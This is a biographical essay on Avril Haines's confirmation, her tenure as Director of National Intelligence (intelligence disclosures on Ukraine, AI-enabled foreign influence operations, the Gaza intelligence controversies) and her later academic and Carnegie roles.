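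In March 2026 the Pentagon and the ODNI were looking for a system that could check new AI models against the needs of particular missions as soon as developers released them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). The government was therefore still looking for some basic tools more than five years after Haines's confirmation.

The Pentagon had cut its independent testing office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, roughly in half. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry, said in the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that the cut signaled faster adoption without the rigorous checks in place since the 1980s. Haines and her co-authors had wanted testing to be both faster and better,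 and halving the office makes better testing much harder.

### Nomination and hearing

Biden announced in November 2020 that he would nominate Haines as DNI. The Senate Intelligence Committee held her hearing on 19 January 2021, the day before Biden's inauguration and less than two weeks after a mob stormed the Capitol. National Guard troops were in the building. Dan Coats, a Republican who had been Donald Trump's first DNI, introduced her.

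Senators from both parties wanted to know whether she would keep politics out of intelligence. She had published an article the previous April warning that Trump's politicisation of the agencies could end in disaster, and she told the senators that in intelligence "there is simply no place for politics—ever". Senator Susan Collins, who co-wrote the law that created the DNI, asked whether the president's daily intelligence briefing would include analysis that contradicted the administration's policies. Haines promised that it would.

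Haines had known Biden for years, and Senator Angus King worried that friendship might make her reluctant to tell Biden things he didn't want to hear. She answered that a DNI should keep more distance from the president than a national security adviser needs to. When King asked what structural changes would protect analysts, she had no specific recommendations yet. She suggested two fairly modest measures, a survey of analysts and more support for the ombudsman who handles complaints about politicised work.

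Warner asked Haines whether China was an adversary. She said it was one in espionage and some other areas, while the United States tried to cooperate with it on issues such as climate change. She added that Biden saw it as a global competitor. She told Collins that she supported a more assertive approach to China than the Obama administration's. Senator Ben Sasse complained that intelligence leaders had promised a shift towards Asia every year without hiring enough Mandarin speakers. Haines said part of the problem was that most senior officials had built their careers on counterterrorism and the Middle East, and agreed to report back on China within six months.

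Most of the technology questions were about cyberattacks. Russian hackers had recently broken into government networks through software made by SolarWinds, and Haines found it alarming that a private firm, not the government, had discovered the breach. Cornyn asked whether treaties could set rules for cyberspace. Haines, a former treaty lawyer, doubted that a treaty was the most useful approach at that stage. She preferred that allies agree on what was unacceptable and warn adversaries how they would respond. She also told Senator Ron Wyden that she would try to publish a framework explaining when the agencies buy Americans' personal data from commercial sellers, and on what legal basis.

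In her opening statement, she had spoken of using new technologies to improve intelligence but had not gone into the testing problems she had described in writing three months earlier.

Biden's allies hoped to confirm her on inauguration day, but Senator Tom Cotton briefly held up the vote over his question about the old interrogation cases. He lifted his hold after she made clear that she did not intend to reopen them. That evening, 20 January 2021, the Senate voted 84 to 10 to make her the first confirmed member of Biden's cabinet.

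## Director of National Intelligence and after, 2021 to 2026

Vice President Kamala Harris swore Haines in on 21 January 2021. Much of Haines's job was coordinating the intelligence agencies. She said at a December 2024 event that the White House and other policymakers sent the ODNI well over a thousand requests a year (Council on Foreign Relations, *A Conversation With Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines*, transcript). They wanted answers that drew on all the agencies and showed where analysts disagreed. When the agencies neglected something the White House cared about, she could set up a small office to push the agencies to address it. One such office, with fewer than ten people, helped connect what drug investigators knew about fentanyl with foreign intelligence on the trade in its ingredients.

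Haines also made more intelligence public. Her first prominent declassification came in February 2021, within weeks of her taking office, when the ODNI published its assessment that Saudi Arabia's crown prince had approved an operation to capture or kill the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Congress had required the release and the Trump administration had refused it, but Haines had promised at her confirmation hearing to comply.

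### Warning of the invasion of Ukraine

In the autumn of 2021, American agencies concluded that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine on a large scale. Some people inside the intelligence community doubted that President Putin would do it, and policymakers questioned the analysts closely. Biden then sent senior officials, including Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, to discuss a possible response with allies, who were even more sceptical. Haines remembered the president telling intelligence officials to show the allies what American agencies were seeing.

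Haines recalled at Columbia University in October 2025 that "Europe didn't believe us," according to the Institute of Global Politics' *IGP Hosts Conversation on US Intelligence Community’s Evolution* (2025). Most Europeans thought an invasion would harm Russia too much to make sense, and many suspected the United States of trying to provoke Putin. Some governments worried that publicity would cause economic alarm or spoil diplomacy. Allies were reluctant even to plan for a war because they feared that doing so would help start one.

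The first disclosures were private. The agencies lowered the classification of some material so that allied governments could read it, and their specialists met counterparts abroad. Haines briefed NATO herself and brought a senior military analyst to answer questions.

The public disclosures included satellite images and written assessments. In early December 2021, officials told the press that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. In January they accused it of sending operatives to stage a fake attack that could serve as a pretext for invasion. On 3 February 2022 the Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, described a Russian plan to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners. The administration hoped that announcing these plots in advance would make them useless.

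These disclosures put intelligence sources at risk. A detail in a public statement can show an adversary which telephone is tapped or which official is talking, and Haines stressed that some informants risk their lives. She said the agencies developed new structures to manage the danger, but gave few details. For the fake video, the government published its conclusion and held back the evidence. When a reporter pressed the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, for proof, Price offered nothing beyond the statement itself. Withholding the evidence protected the source, but it meant the public had to trust agencies that had been badly wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

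### What the disclosures achieved

The disclosures did not deter Russia, which invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Putin may have decided to invade before most of them appeared. The analysts correctly predicted the attack, but many wrongly expected Ukraine to lose quickly.

Haines has a better case that the early sharing helped the allies prepare. She argued that it gave them a basis for working out what they would do if Russia invaded. The agencies also learned from it. In February 2024 remarks quoted in NYU Law's *A discussion with Avril Haines, director of national intelligence*, she explained that allies would question one piece of the American account and offer intelligence of their own, which gave everyone greater confidence in the overall picture.

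The effect on public opinion was mixed. In April 2024 Haines said that the United States had been fairly successful in Europe at countering Russian disinformation about the invasion, but had failed in Africa and most of South America (CSIS, *Global Security Forum 2024*, 2024). Experts who studied the polling for the agencies found that many people in those regions already believed that NATO had provoked the conflict and that Russia was defending itself, so a warning that Russia was inventing a pretext made little sense to them.

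Her explanation is plausible, though it is hard to credit the success in Europe to the disclosures alone. The invasion proved the warnings right, and many Europeans would probably have rejected Russia's story anyway. But people in Africa and South America saw the same invasion and were less persuaded, which suggests that their existing beliefs about NATO mattered a good deal.

Some former officials also feared that using intelligence to build support for a policy would politicise the intelligence. Haines said in December 2024 that she didn't dismiss the concern, but pointed out that governments had shared intelligence for diplomatic purposes long before she took office. As precautions, she took her talking points from the analysts, never cleared them with policymakers, and chose not to appear alongside Blinken or Austin at NATO, to keep her briefing separate from the discussion of what to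 do.

These precautions protected the content of the briefings but did much less to prevent selective release, because an administration still had an incentive to choose the secrets that helped its case. Haines accepted that the approach would not work in every situation, but at Columbia in 2025 she still defended it, saying that it had built trust with allies. She also warned that policymakers would doubt intelligence officials who did not stay neutral on policy.

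### Artificial intelligence, 2021 to 2025

In the 2020 paper on testing machine learning, Haines and her co-authors treated AI mainly as a tool the United States needed to learn to trust. When she was DNI, her clearest public remarks on AI were about how adversaries used it.

At the CSIS event on 24 April 2024, she said Russia was using generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request, to improve the messaging in its influence operations. She treated the threat as an old one, since Russia had run such operations against the United States for decades. China pushed similar stories about American decline, but its use of generative AI was not quite as sophisticated. Russia was also getting better at working through commercial firms, which made it harder for the agencies to trace a campaign to Moscow and even harder to tell the public about it without exposing a source.

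Three weeks later she told the Senate Intelligence Committee that AI helped foreign actors produce convincing messages faster and adapt them to other languages. She cited Slovakia, where a fake recording of a candidate discussing how to rig the vote had spread two days before the September 2023 election. In September 2024, an ODNI update on the coming American election described AI as speeding up foreign influence operations but not yet revolutionising them, a fairly restrained judgment when many people expected a flood of deepfakes. In December, after the election, Haines said that Russia had been the most persistent and active foreign threat to it. She thought the government had become a little better at disrupting such campaigns, though not good enough for anyone to be comfortable.

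Her remarks on technological competition with China were more general. She worried that Russia, which needed Chinese help because of the war, would give China technology that would let it move ahead in some areas. She did not say whether AI was one of them. In her February 2024 talk at NYU, she called China a critical long-term priority that more urgent crises, such as those in the Middle East, could easily push aside.

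She said less about AI as a tool for analysts. In December 2024 she listed adopting technology sensibly among the DNI's management tasks, and wanted technical experts to work with regional specialists. She did not discuss how an analyst should check a machine's output, although her 2020 paper had been about that kind of problem.

Some of the rules on AI that applied under Haines predated her tenure. In July 2020 the ODNI published ethics principles for the intelligence community, which called for human judgment and accountability in the use of AI. In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that covered the intelligence agencies. In it, he directed the ODNI and the NSC staff to review whether intelligence priorities paid enough attention to foreign spying on the American AI industry. An accompanying framework required agencies to assess the risks of high-impact uses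 and prohibited intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless they carried a clear warning.

Haines had more personal responsibility for the framework on commercially sold personal data, which she had discussed with Senator Wyden. It came out in May 2024, after more than two years of work. It sets out principles and a process for acquiring, sharing and using such data, and the agencies report on the subject to Congress. It does not require a warrant for data that the government would need a warrant to collect directly, although civil liberties groups had made that requirement a central demand. Haines admitted that not everyone was happy with the result, but thought critics could now at least point to the parts they disagreed with, a real gain though a smaller one than they wanted.

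In October 2026 Jay Clayton, by then the DNI, also took over the White House's AI portfolio, as DiMolfetta reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026).

### Gaza

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the United States supplied weapons and intelligence for Israel's war in Gaza. Critics asked what Haines knew about possible Israeli war crimes, and whether she had made it harder for the rest of the government to learn about them. Some of her conduct is on the public record, but the most serious allegations depend on what officials have told journalists.

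On 20 December 2023 Jason Crow, a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a former soldier, wrote to Haines asking about intelligence sharing with Israel. He wanted to confirm that the sharing upheld American values and interests, according to his office's *Congressman Crow Sends Letter to ODNI Director Haines* (2023). He supported Israel's campaign against Hamas, but argued that military power alone could not destroy a terrorist ideology and that the way American partners fought mattered. No reply from the ODNI seems to be public.

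On 9 July 2024 Haines said that Iran was trying to exploit American protests against the war in Gaza. She said people tied to its government had posed as activists online, encouraged protests and given protesters money. She added that Americans who protested were expressing their views in good faith, and that the intelligence did not suggest otherwise.

Two weeks later, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, cited her in a speech to Congress but left out her qualification, and called the protesters Iran's "useful idiots". In September 2026, the journalist Akbar Shahid Ahmed reported in the Guardian that Senator Chris Van Hollen later received a classified briefing that indicated the evidence of Iranian involvement was extremely limited.

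Haines was not responsible for Netanyahu's distortion, and warning about foreign interference was part of her job. But if the evidence was as thin as the briefing reportedly suggested, she should have given some idea of the scale in her statement. Readers could not tell whether Iran had paid a handful of people or hundreds, and opponents of the protests could be expected to assume the worst.

Ahmed's article also contained more serious claims about how the ODNI handled intelligence on Israel. He reported that under Haines, the office began requiring other parts of the government to get cabinet-level approval for information about Israel's compliance with international law, a rule that applied to no other country or subject. Officials also described widespread self-censorship. They knew that the administration wanted to keep sending weapons and that a finding of violations could create legal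 obstacles.

He also reported that intelligence on possible Israeli violations passed through Brett McGurk and Amos Hochstein, two White House aides who strongly supported the relationship with Israel, before it reached Haines. If that is accurate, it reversed the usual order, in which White House aides receive intelligence from the DNI.

Five former American officials told Reuters that US intelligence gathered in 2024 showed Israel's own military lawyers had warned of evidence that could support war crimes charges (*US intel found Israeli military lawyers warned there was evidence*, Dawn, 2025). In the last weeks of the administration, policymakers held emergency meetings and debated whether they had to stop sharing intelligence with the Israeli military, partly because they worried about their own legal exposure. According to the online magazine Responsible Statecraft, Haines refused requests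 for an intelligence briefing on the matter and kept her distance from staff who were pressing for an inquiry.

Haines does not appear to have answered these allegations in public, and outsiders cannot check the most important one without the ODNI's internal rules. There could be a legitimate reason for tight control, since intelligence about an ally's confidential legal advice is extremely sensitive and a leak could expose how the agencies got it. That would justify restricting particular reports, but it would not explain a special approval rule for every inquiry about one country's compliance with the law, if the rule worked as Ahmed described.

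The journalist Spencer Ackerman made a broader moral case against her in *The Conscience of a Biden Liberal During Gaza*, an October 2024 opinion piece in Forever Wars. He called the war a genocide and argued that Haines had helped enable it by directing agencies that assisted the Israeli military. He thought she was so committed to fair process that she kept her own views out of decisions, even when the process led to mass death. Officials with far less power had resigned. Ackerman contrasted her with Philippe Lazzarini, the head of the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, who used his limited power to say plainly that children in Gaza would die.

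Ackerman was responding to a sympathetic profile by Erin Banco in Politico, for which Haines had given several interviews. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, people familiar with her thinking told Politico that the war and its civilian deaths had disturbed her. She said that government was often detached from the people its decisions affected, and that as an official you could easily believe you were improving a situation when "you might even have made it worse". She did not say that this had happened in Gaza.

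Ackerman's comparison with Lazzarini is not entirely fair, because a DNI who campaigned publicly against the president's policy would lose the neutrality the job requires, though she could have resigned. But neutrality does not excuse what is alleged about access to information, because a neutral intelligence chief has to deliver unwelcome findings to the people who need them. Haines had promised the Senate she would do this, and in the months before the invasion of Ukraine she had worked hard to get intelligence to sceptical readers. If the accounts about Israel are true, her office did roughly the opposite when the intelligence threatened the administration's policy.

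### Columbia, Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment

Haines left office on 20 January 2025. She returned to Columbia as a Carnegie distinguished fellow at its Institute of Global Politics, and in the 2025–26 academic year she was also a visiting fellow at All Souls College, Oxford.

Haines had told Politico that she hoped to contribute to a more ethical society in the next phase of her working life. In October 2025 she gave a lecture on the subject in New York, Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Decision-Making in National Security* (2025). The council studies ethics in international affairs and is separate from the Carnegie Endowment. She drew on her career to discuss how to build strong public institutions, then talked about public service with the council's president, Joel Rosenthal.

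Her talk at Columbia that month was more about the craft of intelligence. She said that openly available information now often complements what human sources provide, and sometimes replaces it. She thought the agencies would have to adapt to a more open world while staying focused on their main purpose.

The Carnegie Endowment chose her to succeed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its president. In her statement on the appointment, she said that working in government had taught her "both the power and the limits" of what governments can do alone, and that the ideas that lead to action often come from outside government. She listed rapid technological change among the world's problems but did not mention AI, and she seems to have said little about AI in public since leaving office.

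In November 2026 Haines gave the keynote address at the first event of Harvard Law School's National Security Law & Policy Initiative. The school had set up the initiative to study national security at a time of disruption to both the American constitutional system and the postwar international order (Harvard Law School, 2026). Haines called for rethinking that international order, according to Harvard Law Today's *Avril Haines calls for rethinking the international order* (2026).
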